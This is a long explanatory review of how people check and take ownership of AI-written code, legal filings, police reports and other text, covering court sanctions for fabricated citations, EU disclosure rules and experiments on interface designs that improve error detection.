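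Reviewers may pay less attention to a change when the code looks polished. AI code often looks clean and follows the usual conventions, and one source warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Untidy code written by a person may suggest carelessness and prompt the reviewer to look harder, but an agent can write a serious mistake as neatly as the rest of its code.

Polish could make reviewers miss more faults in two ways. It could lower their sensitivity by making faulty code look more like sound code, and it could raise their criterion for flagging a fault by making them relax. Some programmers respond with deliberate suspicion. One wrote, "I read every line like it's a puzzle." Reading this closely should counter the relaxation and may reveal faults that the polish hides, but it takes time. Agarwal and colleagues expect the volume of AI code to make reviews shallower, so reviewers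 may be unable to read slowly when they most need to.

In the theory, accountability is a reason for deeper review. One source claimed that reviews improve when a team refuses to accept "the AI did it" as an excuse, because people then know that they own the output. But the theory also links review to ownership in the other direction. Another source wrote, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it." Programmers thus describe both causal directions, which Latif and colleagues' survey cannot separate.

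Agarwal and colleagues present all this as a theory to test. Their sources include companies with products to sell and people with unusually strong opinions, and language models may have written some of the posts.

### Is the person who prompted the code its author?

A programmer who asks an agent for a change and then approves it might be reviewing her own work or someone else's. How we classify her approval affects how much independent review AI code appears to get. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who took part in reviewing each project's merged pull requests, then averaged the results across projects.

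| People who took part in the review | AI pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the prompter or author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

(The share with no review is higher here than the 12 per cent for February 2026 because these averages cover the whole period and give small projects as much weight as large ones.)

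If the prompter counts as the author, 25.4 per cent of AI pull requests received an independent review, compared with 48 per cent of human ones. If the agent counts as the author and the prompter as an independent reviewer, the figure for AI pull requests rises to 65.5 per cent. AI code then seems to get more independent review than human code, although the amount of review hasn't changed. Agarwal and colleagues consider both definitions of authorship defensible.

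How well a developer can check an agent's code depends on whether the error came from the agent or from her own request. If the agent adds a division by zero, she did not write the line and has little reason to defend it, so she can catch the error as well as a colleague could, provided she reads the diff. But suppose she asks the agent to let students retry a failed payment and forgets to say that a retry must not charge them twice. The agent does exactly what she asked, so comparing the code with her request will not reveal the mistake. A colleague who starts from what students need has a better chance of noticing it.

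A written specification may not solve this, since the agent may have written that too. In Pinto and colleagues' course, agents committed 69 per cent of the specifications, sometimes after a prompt of a few words. Students who checked the code against these specifications were largely comparing the agent's work with its own account of the task. Tests can have the same weakness because, as Rahman and colleagues point out, an AI-generated test may repeat the mistaken assumption in the code and pass.

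A colleague reviewing human-written code can ask the author why it works the way it does. For AI code, Rahman and colleagues call the prompter a "partial substitute" for an author, someone who can be held responsible but may not be able to explain the change. One reviewer in their study wrote, "With AI-generated code there's no author intent to appeal to." To verify complicated logic, 71 per cent of reviewers said they would ask a human author for clarification, but only 50 per cent said they would ask a prompter.

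Reviewers seem to want more than the name of someone responsible for the code. Asked which information would be most useful before they started, they chose the name of someone who would maintain the code about equally often for human changes (14 per cent) and AI changes (13 per cent). But they chose the statement "I can explain and maintain this change" about twice as often for AI changes (34 per cent) as for human ones (16 per cent). A prompter who can truthfully make that statement has probably read the code closely, but anyone can sign it without doing so.

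None of these researchers compared how many errors prompters and their colleagues catch in the same change. Researchers could do so by planting some errors in the agent's code and others in the request. Until someone does, it is safer to treat the prompter as the author and to ask for a second reviewer wherever a mistake in the request would have serious consequences.

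## Rules that treat a signature as proof of review

Many rules hold a person responsible for a draft once they approve it, no matter who or what wrote it. US federal courts rely on a lawyer's signature, police departments rely on an officer's, and guidance on AI-drafted clinical notes relies on the physician's approval. EU law lets publishers leave out an AI label if someone has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Court records can show who had to answer for an error and sometimes who looked for it, but not whether the signer felt the text was theirs.

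### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign every motion or other paper that a represented party files in a US federal civil case. By signing or filing it, or relying on it later, the lawyer certifies that he or she believes existing law supports its legal arguments, or that there is a serious argument for changing the law. The lawyer also certifies a belief that evidence supports its factual claims or probably will. These beliefs must be "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

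A lawyer who signs a paper certifies that she made a reasonable inquiry first, not that she wrote it or that every statement in it is true. Courts apply an objective standard, so a lawyer who sincerely believed a fictitious case was real can still break the rule by failing to look it up. The rule has no wording specific to AI. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan's *Amendments to Federal Rules Effective December 1, 2025* (2025) does not list it among the changed civil rules, and it was still in force in late 2026.

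The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit over a passenger's knee injury, which Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) recounts. Steven Schwartz researched and wrote a filing for the passenger. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it, declaring that its contents were true. LoDuca had read it for "flow" and large grammatical errors. He had not looked up any of the cases it cited, several of which ChatGPT had invented, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

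Schwartz had searched for the full text of one decision and failed to find it, but he let it go before the court. He testified that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to get. "I just never thought it could be made up," he said. Castel doubted parts of this account. If it is right, Schwartz failed differently from LoDuca, who never looked. Schwartz saw strong evidence of a fault and explained it away, which suggests that his criterion for objecting was too high.

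The court imposed a $5,000 penalty for more than a failure to check. Castel found bad faith, partly because the lawyers stood by the cases after the airline's lawyers and the court had questioned them. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the problem early.

### Five names on two motions

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025) gives a fuller account of who drafted, signed and checked court filings, based on lawyers' declarations and a hearing. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner in Alabama, was suing the former head of the state's prison system. In May 2025, the defence filed two motions containing five false citations from ChatGPT.

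| Lawyer | Part in the motions | What the lawyer checked |
|---|---|---|
| William Cranford | Drafted, signed and filed both | Grammar and typing errors in the added passages |
| Matthew Reeves, a partner | Added the ChatGPT citations to both | None of the citations |
| William Lunsford, head of the group | Allowed his name on both | Scanned the facts and headings of one; did not review the other |
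| Daniel Chism | Named on the first | Nothing |
| Lynette Potter | Named on the second by mistake | Nothing |

Each motion had four names on it, and nobody had looked up the new citations. Cranford normally didn't check citations that his supervisors added. In the first motion, he could see Reeves's additions as tracked changes, but he still didn't check them. He could tell that the words came from his boss but not that they came from a chatbot, which might have worried him more.

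Lunsford read the motion quickly because Reeves had already been through it. Cranford signed it without verifying its contents, though he said at the hearing that by signing he was "verifying and accepting responsibility" for them.

Rule 11 did not apply because it excludes motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. The judge, Anna Manasco, thought this gap was unintended. Alabama's professional rule on honesty towards courts covers only knowing falsehoods, and two of the three lawyers she punished had not known that ChatGPT was involved. She therefore used the court's inherent power to punish bad faith, or conduct that amounts to it. She publicly reprimanded Cranford, Reeves and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not punish Chism, Potter or the firm.

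The firm had warned its lawyers about AI errors in June 2023 and required written permission and full checks. After the hearing, it paid another law firm to verify more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings by these lawyers since April 2023. The review found no other fabricated cases. Trusting a colleague's citations had apparently caused no such problem for two years, which may be why the lawyers kept doing it.

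### What the number of cases shows

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported that it held 2,334 cases worldwide on 23 November 2026. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

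Charlotin's database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. It leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. Vaquill, a legal data company, went through the US entries in October 2026 and found that only 116 of the 587 involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction.

The total also cannot give an error rate, because no one knows how many filings contain AI text. Many probably do. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases.

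New cases have become less frequent. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end at about 200, though some decisions probably reach the database late. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. If he is right, lawyers are receiving fewer fakes and may not be catching a larger share of them.

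If invented cases become rarer, the remaining errors could also be harder to spot. Hicks notes that AI can cite a real case for a point the case does not support. Software can confirm within seconds that the case exists, but somebody has to read it to check that it supports the point. A 2026 change to one state's court rules, quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), requires filings to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". That is more specific than Rule 11, but a lawyer could still sign without checking them.

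### Why a fine may not make a lawyer look

Manasco argued that fines and embarrassment do not deter, because otherwise "there would not be so many cases to cite". Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to mid-October. But lawyers were also using AI more, so fines may have prevented some cases even as the total rose.

A rough calculation shows why a fine might have little effect:

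expected fine = chance of a fake citation × chance that someone notices it × size of the fine

Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among the US lawyer entries that recorded a dollar amount, counting some awards of legal fees. If a lawyer thinks that one filing in 200 contains a fake case and that the court will notice every one, the expected fine is $15 per filing, much less than the time to look up every case costs. Disqualification and public disgrace make the penalty more severe, as Manasco intended. But a lawyer who thinks there is no chance of a fake will expect no penalty, however severe it is. LoDuca testified that it "never crossed my mind" that the cases were bogus.

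A lawyer who has been caught citing fake cases may do it again even after a warning. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to repeat the mistake and then cited nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

Courts also reward people for taking responsibility for errors. In a Delaware case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors anyway. Such leniency gives lawyers a reason to correct the record quickly, which may save the other side a good deal of work, but it gives them less reason to read the filing beforehand.

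### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, drafts a report using the audio from an officer's body camera. The officer can first add details by speaking or typing. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* likens these details to "an informal memo for your eyes only", which the software polishes and works into the narrative. The finished draft can therefore mix what the microphone recorded with what the officer remembers in the same prose.

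The software leaves bracketed gaps for missing facts, such as the reason for giving a driver a warning instead of a citation. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organisation, calls these gaps one of the product's "purported safeguards". The officer must deal with each gap, but she can delete it instead of filling it in. Police departments can also turn on a setting that inserts obvious errors in the draft for the officer to remove.

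These are seeded errors in daily use. They can reveal an officer who has not read the draft at all, but they are a poor test of whether she would catch the realistic mistakes that matter in court. An officer who only skims the draft could remove every absurd sentence and still miss "he said he hit her", which looks normal even if the man said that he had *not* hit her.

When she has finished, the officer signs an acknowledgement. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it states that Draft One generated the report and that she has reviewed and edited it to match her recollection. Memory is a weak standard because reading the draft before recalling the event herself may influence what she remembers. She may also overlook a missing detail, as people did when editing AI drafts of audio description. The footage would be a more independent check, but the acknowledgement does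 not require her to watch it.

The City of Boulder tells residents that an officer's approval ensures "accuracy and ownership of the information", although it also acknowledges that the narratives can contain mistakes. Approval makes the officer responsible for the report, but it can ensure accuracy only if the officer finds the mistakes.

Axon argues that officers already sign reports they did not write, since many dictate them over the phone and approve the typed version. The comparison is only partly convincing, because an officer who dictates has chosen every fact and most of the words, and can check the typed version against what she just said. An officer using Draft One may be reading some of the sentences for the first time.

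Comparing the original draft with the signed report would show what the officer changed, but the draft may no longer exist. Axon advertises that its log records when the software produced a draft and when the officer signed off, "without storing the draft itself". *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* quotes an Axon manager as saying this was "by design", to avoid creating "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. The EFF, a digital rights group, objects that nobody can then tell whether officers edit the drafts carefully or rubber-stamp them. But practice may vary, as an Axon document about a newer feature refers to original drafts that "remain unchanged in their source systems".

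California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police reports written wholly or partly with AI to disclose that fact and name the program. The officer must sign to verify that she reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct, which is a stricter standard than requiring them to match her memory. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage or audio it drew on.

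A defence lawyer who obtains the draft and the recording can compare both with the signed report, which should make careless approval riskier for the officer. But the law does not require anyone to compare them, and the number of edits alone would be a poor measure of how well the officer checked, as with the physicians' messages.

### Published text that needs no label

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated or altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Under the Act's timetable, this duty began to apply on 2 August 2026. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies.

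Apart from an exception for law enforcement, a publisher can omit the disclosure only if the text has "undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The editorial exception makes sense for a newspaper that checks an AI draft as thoroughly as a reporter's copy. Readers would learn little about such an article's reliability from a label, and the newspaper cannot blame the model if it publishes a libel.

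Article 50(4) also gives publishers a reason to claim editorial control. Suppose a local news site has a model write a story about the council's budget, and an editor skims it for two minutes and publishes it unchanged. If the site labels the story, some readers may trust it less. The site may avoid the label by saying that a person reviewed the story, and it probably takes on no new responsibility by doing so, because it was already responsible for what it published. Article 50(4) sets no minimum time for the review and does not specify whether the editor must check the facts. A regulator might reject two minutes as too little, but readers could not tell from the unlabelled story how brief the review was.

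One participant in Draxler and colleagues' postcard experiment gave much the same reason for leaving out the AI. The exception may therefore make the AI ghostwriter effect more common in print, because the law allows it. Whether it also leads to better editing depends on how much evidence of review regulators demand.

### Does having to answer for a decision improve checking?

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the flight simulation study that Kupfer and colleagues cite. Participants could miss a problem because the automation did not point it out, or follow a wrong instruction although more reliable instruments contradicted it. They made fewer such errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Answering for something else, such as speed, did not bring the same benefit.

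This is evidence that accountability can cause scrutiny, because the researchers assigned the accountability. It also suggests that people check better when they must answer specifically for accuracy. An officer whose sergeant praises her for finishing reports quickly is also accountable, but mainly for speed.

The effect is not reliable, though, since accountability made no clear difference to Mosier and colleagues' pilots or Kupfer and colleagues' would-be managers. One possible reason is timing. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed earlier research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thought mainly when people learn of it before forming a view, and expect to explain how they decided to someone whose opinion they do not know. People who must justify a decision they have already made tend to defend it. Signing at the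 end of a long edit could likewise lead people to defend the draft, particularly if they have come to think of it as their own.

People may also need to believe that someone will check their work for errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites research on service workers who neglected to validate AI content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. If no one follows up on a signature, people may soon sign without reviewing the text.

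Moving the signature to the top of a form once looked like an easy improvement. In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people gave more honest information when they signed a declaration before filling in a form rather than after. Their evidence included what appeared to be a field experiment in which car insurance customers reported their mileage. Several government agencies adopted the idea.

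In *Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty* (2020), a team that included all of the original researchers found no effect in five related experiments with 4,559 people or in a close replication of one of the original experiments with 1,235 people. In 2021, the research blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

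The failure removes one argument for putting the declaration first, but it doesn't show that signatures are useless, since the claim was about how the timing of a signature affects honesty. A driver who understates her mileage knows roughly what the true figure is, whereas a lawyer with a fake citation may not know that anything is wrong. Even if signing made everyone perfectly honest, LoDuca would still not have known that the cases were invented.

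Researchers could test whether signing improves checking by giving reviewers the same drafts, seeded with realistic errors, and randomly assigning each reviewer to sign the draft, sign it knowing that someone would audit the result, or submit it without signing. They would need to count the correct passages that reviewers wrongly flagged as well as the errors they caught. The drafts retained in California could support a similar test in police departments. If some departments began auditing a random sample of reports against the footage before others did, researchers could see whether fewer errors survived once officers knew about the audits.

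## Interface and workflow designs that have been tested

Signature rules make people answerable for a draft but mostly leave them to work out how to check it. Designers and managers can change the work itself by deciding who writes the first version, how the AI's text looks on the page, and what a person has to do before accepting it. Researchers testing these changes usually measure either how much people feel the text is theirs or how many errors they catch, but seldom both.

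### Who writes the first version

Gero, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Planning to Revision*, varied the stage at which AI helped 253 people write a short essay. AI help at any stage lowered people's sense of ownership, only slightly when it helped with planning and most when it wrote the draft. Although the AI based its drafts on people's own outlines, it contributed significantly more ideas when drafting than when helping people plan. The essays also got better as the AI contributed more, so people who write everything themselves may produce worse essays.

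*Write the bad first draft yourself*, an online training module, also reports that people in this experiment who received a draft credited the AI with 56.9 per cent of the text and 26.9 per cent of the ideas. An outline evidently leaves a good deal to fill in. If the analyst's outline had contained only the words "growth in the north", the chatbot would have had to supply a figure and perhaps a reason, and she would have had to check both.

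People who edited an AI draft changed it more than others changed their own prose, but they kept about nine in ten of the AI's five-word sequences. In a 250-word essay, changing five scattered words or rewriting one 20-word sentence would leave about the same share intact. The essays had no clear stakes, and a single question measured ownership. Gero and colleagues measured ownership and quality, but not whether people caught errors.

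An earlier experiment, *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), similarly found that people felt less ownership of argumentative essays when ChatGPT generated the content than when they did most of the writing themselves, with or without its help.

Users of the mental health writing assistant in *PeerPen* also preferred to write first. One felt most secure when they wrote a reply and then had the system strengthen it. Another felt they had been editing the AI's work and thought it would have been better to write first and have the AI edit. *PeerPen* suggests that who writes first matters more than how much each contributes, but the two are hard to separate because people who write first usually end up with more of their own words in the text.

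Lee and colleagues' experiment with office workers gives stronger support for writing first. According to the training module, the collaborative group wrote a draft by hand before using AI to refine it. This group kept its sense of ownership. The people who copied the AI's answers were more satisfied at first, but they were the least satisfied of the three groups after a later task they had to do unaided. People's satisfaction with a tool right after using it may therefore be a poor guide to whether it suits them.

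Writing a rough draft first could also help people catch errors, whether or not it affects their sense of ownership. An analyst who copies "4 per cent" from the spreadsheet into her own draft has a correct version to compare with the chatbot's. The software can show her what the chatbot changed, so she can concentrate on those passages. However, if she types the wrong figure herself, the chatbot may improve the wording and leave the figure uncorrected. None of these experiments tested whether people who write first send out fewer errors.

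A model can also ask questions and leave the writing to the person. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people to think of new uses for car sensors. Some worked with a model that rewrote their ideas, some with one that asked questions, and some with one that offered tips. Others used an ordinary chatbot or no AI. Experts from the car industry rated the ideas.

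When the model rewrote people's ideas, quality rose substantially, but people felt less ownership and their ideas became more alike. Having the model ask questions or offer tips also improved quality, while preserving ownership and the variety of ideas. A second experiment, in which 640 people developed product ideas, supported these findings. Maier and colleagues did not measure error detection, and a proposed use for a sensor cannot be wrong in the same way as a sales figure. But a chatbot that asked the analyst why the northern region had grown would at least make her look for the reason herself instead of approving one it had written.

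Rewards can change how much AI text people keep, even when the software stays the same. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote product pitches, half of them with an AI assistant. Assistant users paid for originality kept less of its text word for word than those paid for technical quality, though they still used the assistant. Their writing also scored somewhat lower on technical quality. The experiments didn't measure ownership or error detection, and it would be useful to test the effect of paying people for accuracy.

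### Making the text feel more like one's own

Joshi and Vogel found in earlier work that people felt more ownership of a generated story when they had to write a longer prompt. A strict minimum length would be irritating in everyday software, so in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2026) they made short prompts tedious to send instead.

In the first experiment, 29 people could send a prompt of 150 words or more immediately. To send a shorter one, they had to hold down a button for up to 60 seconds or move a slider up and down up to 225 times. The required time or number of movements fell as they typed, so someone who had written 15 words had to hold the button for 54 seconds or move the slider 203 times.

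People wrote longer prompts with the hold-down button and the slider than with an ordinary button, and felt more ownership of the stories. They also reported more mental demand, effort and frustration. The median prompt was only 35 words with the hold-down button and 49 with the slider, so the typical person still held the button for about 46 seconds or moved the slider about 150 times. Everyone used the ordinary button first so that the other methods wouldn't influence the results for it, which means some of the rise in ownership could have come from practice.

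In a second experiment, with 30 people, the software also suggested ways to expand the prompt. Prompts became longer again, but ownership did not rise further. Perhaps extra words add little to ownership when the AI suggested what to add. Joshi and Vogel did not measure error detection in either experiment.

*Who Owns the Text?* tested whether suggestions in a person's own style would feel more like theirs. Its 176 participants wrote an email without AI, a proposal with ordinary AI suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from a coach called Emma. For half of them, the model based its suggestions on a sample of their earlier writing. This personalisation raised their sense of ownership by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, which made up for roughly half of the loss that came with AI assistance. It also increased the share of AI text that people put into their documents by five percentage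 points.

The size of the loss is uncertain because the text written without AI was always an email, and people may feel differently about emails than about proposals. The effect of personalisation is more reliable because the researchers assigned it randomly. But *Who Owns the Text?* did not measure whether people caught errors in the suggestions.

There are several reasons to doubt that writers would catch more errors in personalised AI text. Suppose AI text makes up 40 per cent of a letter and personalisation raises this to 45 per cent. The letter now contains an eighth more AI text and, if errors are spread evenly through that text, an eighth more errors. A writer who used to miss half of them would have to miss no more than 44 per cent to avoid sending out more errors than before.

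Two designs that increase a writer's sense of ownership by the same amount could have different effects on whether she catches errors, depending on what makes the text feel like hers. To write a longer prompt, she has to decide what the text should contain, which gives her something to check the result against. Personalisation gives her familiar phrasing but no new knowledge of the facts. It may even make checking harder by removing differences in style that would have shown her which sentences the AI wrote.

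People can also accept more AI text while feeling less ownership of it, as they did in *AI Personalization Paradox*. A company that measured only ownership could miss that people were accepting more AI text.

### Labels and provenance displays

A provenance display shows which passages of a text came from the model and which from the person. An early example was HaLLMark, a prototype that Hoque and colleagues described in 2024. It recorded a writer's exchanges with a language model and showed how the model had contributed to the text. Thirteen creative writers tried it, and the researchers concluded that it helped the writers keep a sense of control and ownership. They did not test whether it helped anyone find planted errors.

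The editor in *Who Owns the Text?* shows AI suggestions in grey and turns them black once the writer accepts them. The writer can see which words came from the AI when she decides whether to use them, but not when she rereads the document before sending it. A lasting mark would be more useful for that final check, or for a colleague who reviews the document later.

Even a lasting mark shows only who wrote a sentence, not whether it is true. If the chatbot wrote most of the analyst's page, nearly everything would be highlighted, and the wrong figure would look the same as the correct ones. A link from each figure to its cell in the spreadsheet would probably help her more.

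The software company Atlassian tested a label that described a draft's stage instead of its source. It had 903 office workers review a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two serious flaws. It called for a self-help website without a plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of the number of requests. Workers read either a rough version, a version that AI had polished, or the polished version with the words "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback.

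Reviewers who read the polished version without a label were 22 per cent less likely than reviewers of the rough version to flag the missing plan, and 15 per cent less likely to flag the poor measure of success. They spent 62 per cent more time on the review, so a longer review does not necessarily mean better checking. They were also 18 per cent less willing to give feedback and 2.5 times as likely to regard the proposal as highly finalised.

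Atlassian's published figures only partly support its conclusion that the label "almost entirely negates" the effect of the polish. With the label, the share of reviewers who saw the proposal as highly finalised fell from 37 to 21 per cent, and willingness to criticise returned to the level for the rough version. But Atlassian does not report how many flaws these reviewers caught. The label also came with a request for feedback, which may have caused most of the change.

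The percentages for missed flaws are relative, and Atlassian does not give the underlying rates or say how often reviewers objected to parts that were sound. Reviewers may have noticed flaws in the polished proposal but kept quiet because it seemed too late to raise them. If so, the label would help by making them more willing to object, and asking for criticism might work as well. The study measured error detection but not ownership, and the reviewers were looking at a colleague's proposal. People who have just polished their own draft already know what stage it has reached, so the label may not help them much.

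Labels that name AI as the source can have unwanted effects. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands to rate three slogans encouraging the public to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but the researchers told each participant, at random, that an AI or a human professional had written them. At the end, they invited participants to contribute their own slogan.

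People who thought an AI had written the slogans found the task slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations. They were also 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer a slogan, a drop of about 13 per cent relative to the average, and the Dutch participants accounted for most of it. People trusted the AI less to write a good slogan and rated its supposed work lower, so a belief that the AI had done the job better does not explain the drop.

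This suggests that an AI label could make reviewers more doubtful of a text and less willing to work on it. But Nikolova and colleagues measured neither ownership nor error detection, and writing an optional slogan is very different from checking a report. They also cite an experiment by Abel and Johnson in which an AI label made people put more effort into a later reading task. This evidence is too weak to justify avoiding provenance displays, but tests of them should measure how much work reviewers do as well as how much they trust the text.

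### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think or commit to a view before they can accept AI output. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three with a decision aid. Depending on the version, people had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for the recommendation, or ask to see it. These steps reduced overreliance on the AI more than explanations of its advice did. But Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) point out in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* that people gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best. A company that chooses features by user approval would tend to remove the ones that prevent the most errors.

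Ashktorab and colleagues tested forcing functions on written answers. They gave 34 employees of a large company eight questions about topics such as parental leave and travel. Each question came with an official document and an AI-drafted answer. Half of the drafts contained hallucinations, meaning plausible statements that the document did not support. The participants knew that the AI could be wrong and that they should check its answers against the document.

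Each person tried one of three functions, which was switched on for half of their questions:

- Formulate: the person wrote an answer before seeing the AI's draft, and could then submit either version or combine them.
- Read First: the person read the document before seeing the question and the draft.
- Highlight: coloured shading showed which sentences in the document were most similar to the draft.

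The researchers then judged whether each answer was accurate, complete and faithful to the document, without knowing which condition it came from. The forcing functions improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from hallucinations. With only about 11 people per function, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. It measured the quality of the final answers, which depends partly on catching errors, and did not measure ownership.

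Some people added the AI's draft to an answer they had already got right, even when the two conflicted. For example, if an employee asked how long a benefit lasts, a participant might write the correct period from the document and then paste the AI's wrong one underneath. A text box has room for both answers, whereas in a decision task a person who disagrees with the AI has to choose one. A tool that makes people write first should therefore also make them resolve any contradictions before they submit.

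The Highlight function has a different weakness. It shaded text by similarity of meaning, but a false answer can closely resemble the sentence it gets wrong. For example, "The benefit lasts 13 weeks" is very similar to "The benefit lasts 26 weeks". The shading can help a reader find the right sentence, but she still has to compare the numbers.

Requiring people to write down their reasons had clearer results. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) ran an experiment in a university data science class. Students wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions. Four were sound. The others cited an invented or misapplied theory, recommended irrelevant data, misinterpreted possible results, or proposed a structure that did not suit a proposal. The main comparison involved 129 students, who all accepted or rejected each suggestion separately. About half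 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

Students who gave reasons accepted 41 per cent of the flawed suggestions, and those who did not accepted 65 per cent. The students who gave reasons also accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions (86 against 81 per cent), though that difference could be due to chance. In the table, a hit is a flawed suggestion that was rejected, and a false alarm is a sound one that was rejected. Sensitivity and criterion are calculated from each group's averages.

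| What students had to do | Flawed suggestions rejected | Sound suggestions rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject each one | 35% | 19% | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Accept or reject each one and give a reason | 59% | 14% | 1.31 | 0.43 |

Giving reasons made students much better at telling flawed suggestions from sound ones, and did not simply make them object more. In Flores Cruz's experiment, by contrast, slower presentation led participants to catch more errors but also to flag more text that was correct. Everyone in Tao and colleagues' main comparison saw a notice that AI content can include mistakes, but the students who did not have to give reasons still accepted nearly two thirds of the flawed suggestions.

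Students often gave weak reasons for their decisions. They defended flawed suggestions with phrases such as "worth adding" and "extra evidence always nice", or repeated the AI's description of the benefits. Many who rejected the irrelevant data or the unsuitable structure called the change unnecessary, sometimes without explaining why. Some of the hits therefore came from students who had not identified the fault. Students usually did identify the fault when the AI had misinterpreted results, perhaps because they could spot a logical mistake without knowing outside facts.

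Tao and colleagues studied error detection, not the effect on ownership. But the students were deciding what changes to make to proposals they had submitted as their own, and about half said they had written theirs without AI. Having written the text evidently did not stop many of them from accepting bad changes to it. The exercise was anonymous, so they also had little to lose from mistakes.

Among students who did not simply accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was about two minutes without reasons and five minutes with them. With reasons, the average student accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion. Whether that justifies the extra time, roughly three minutes, depends on how much harm the suggestion would have done.

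### How much checking is worth the time

Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* (2026) offers a model for weighing time spent checking against the consequences of missed errors. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once but then lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

In the model, a draft contains a serious error with probability q. If there is one, it takes an average of κ minutes to find. The chance of finding it within V minutes is:

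chance of finding the error = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

An error takes R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it, and costs someone c minutes later if she does not. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it is likely to save more than a minute later. This gives a break-even error rate, q†, below which checking does not pay, and a best checking time for drafts above it:

q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

best checking time = κ × ln(q ÷ q†)

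Suppose one in ten of the chatbot's summaries contains a serious error. The analyst takes an average of five minutes to find an error and ten to repair it, while missing one loses her ten hours. The break-even error rate is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85 per cent. The summaries' error rate is well above that, so she should check each one for 5 × ln(10 ÷ 0.85), or about 12 minutes. The table compares this with what she would do if she thought only one summary in a hundred was wrong.

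| Error rate she believes | Minutes spent checking | Summaries sent with an error | Average repair time | Average later cost | Total minutes per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | 12.3 | 0.85% | 0.9 | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| 1% (too low) | 0.8 | 8.5% | 0.2 | 50.8 | 51.8 |

The overconfident analyst seems to save about 12 minutes per summary, but her organisation loses more than 33 minutes once the missed errors are found.

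In this model, a better chatbot would save her time but would not reduce the number of errors she sends out until it was accurate enough that she didn't need to check its work. If its error rate fell from 10 to 5 per cent, she could stop checking after about nine minutes, but 0.85 per cent of the summaries she sent would still contain an error. If instead a link to the spreadsheet halved the time needed to find an error, she could stop after about eight minutes, and only 0.42 per cent would contain one. Designs that make facts easier to check can therefore both save time and reduce errors.

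Lijo does not discuss ownership, but it could matter in the model in two ways. If the analyst thinks a summary is less likely to be wrong because it feels like hers, she will stop checking too soon, as in the table's second row. If familiarity makes errors harder to see, κ goes up. With κ at ten minutes, she should check for almost 18 minutes and would still send out twice as many errors. A reminder of the chatbot's record might correct her belief but would not change her familiarity with the page.

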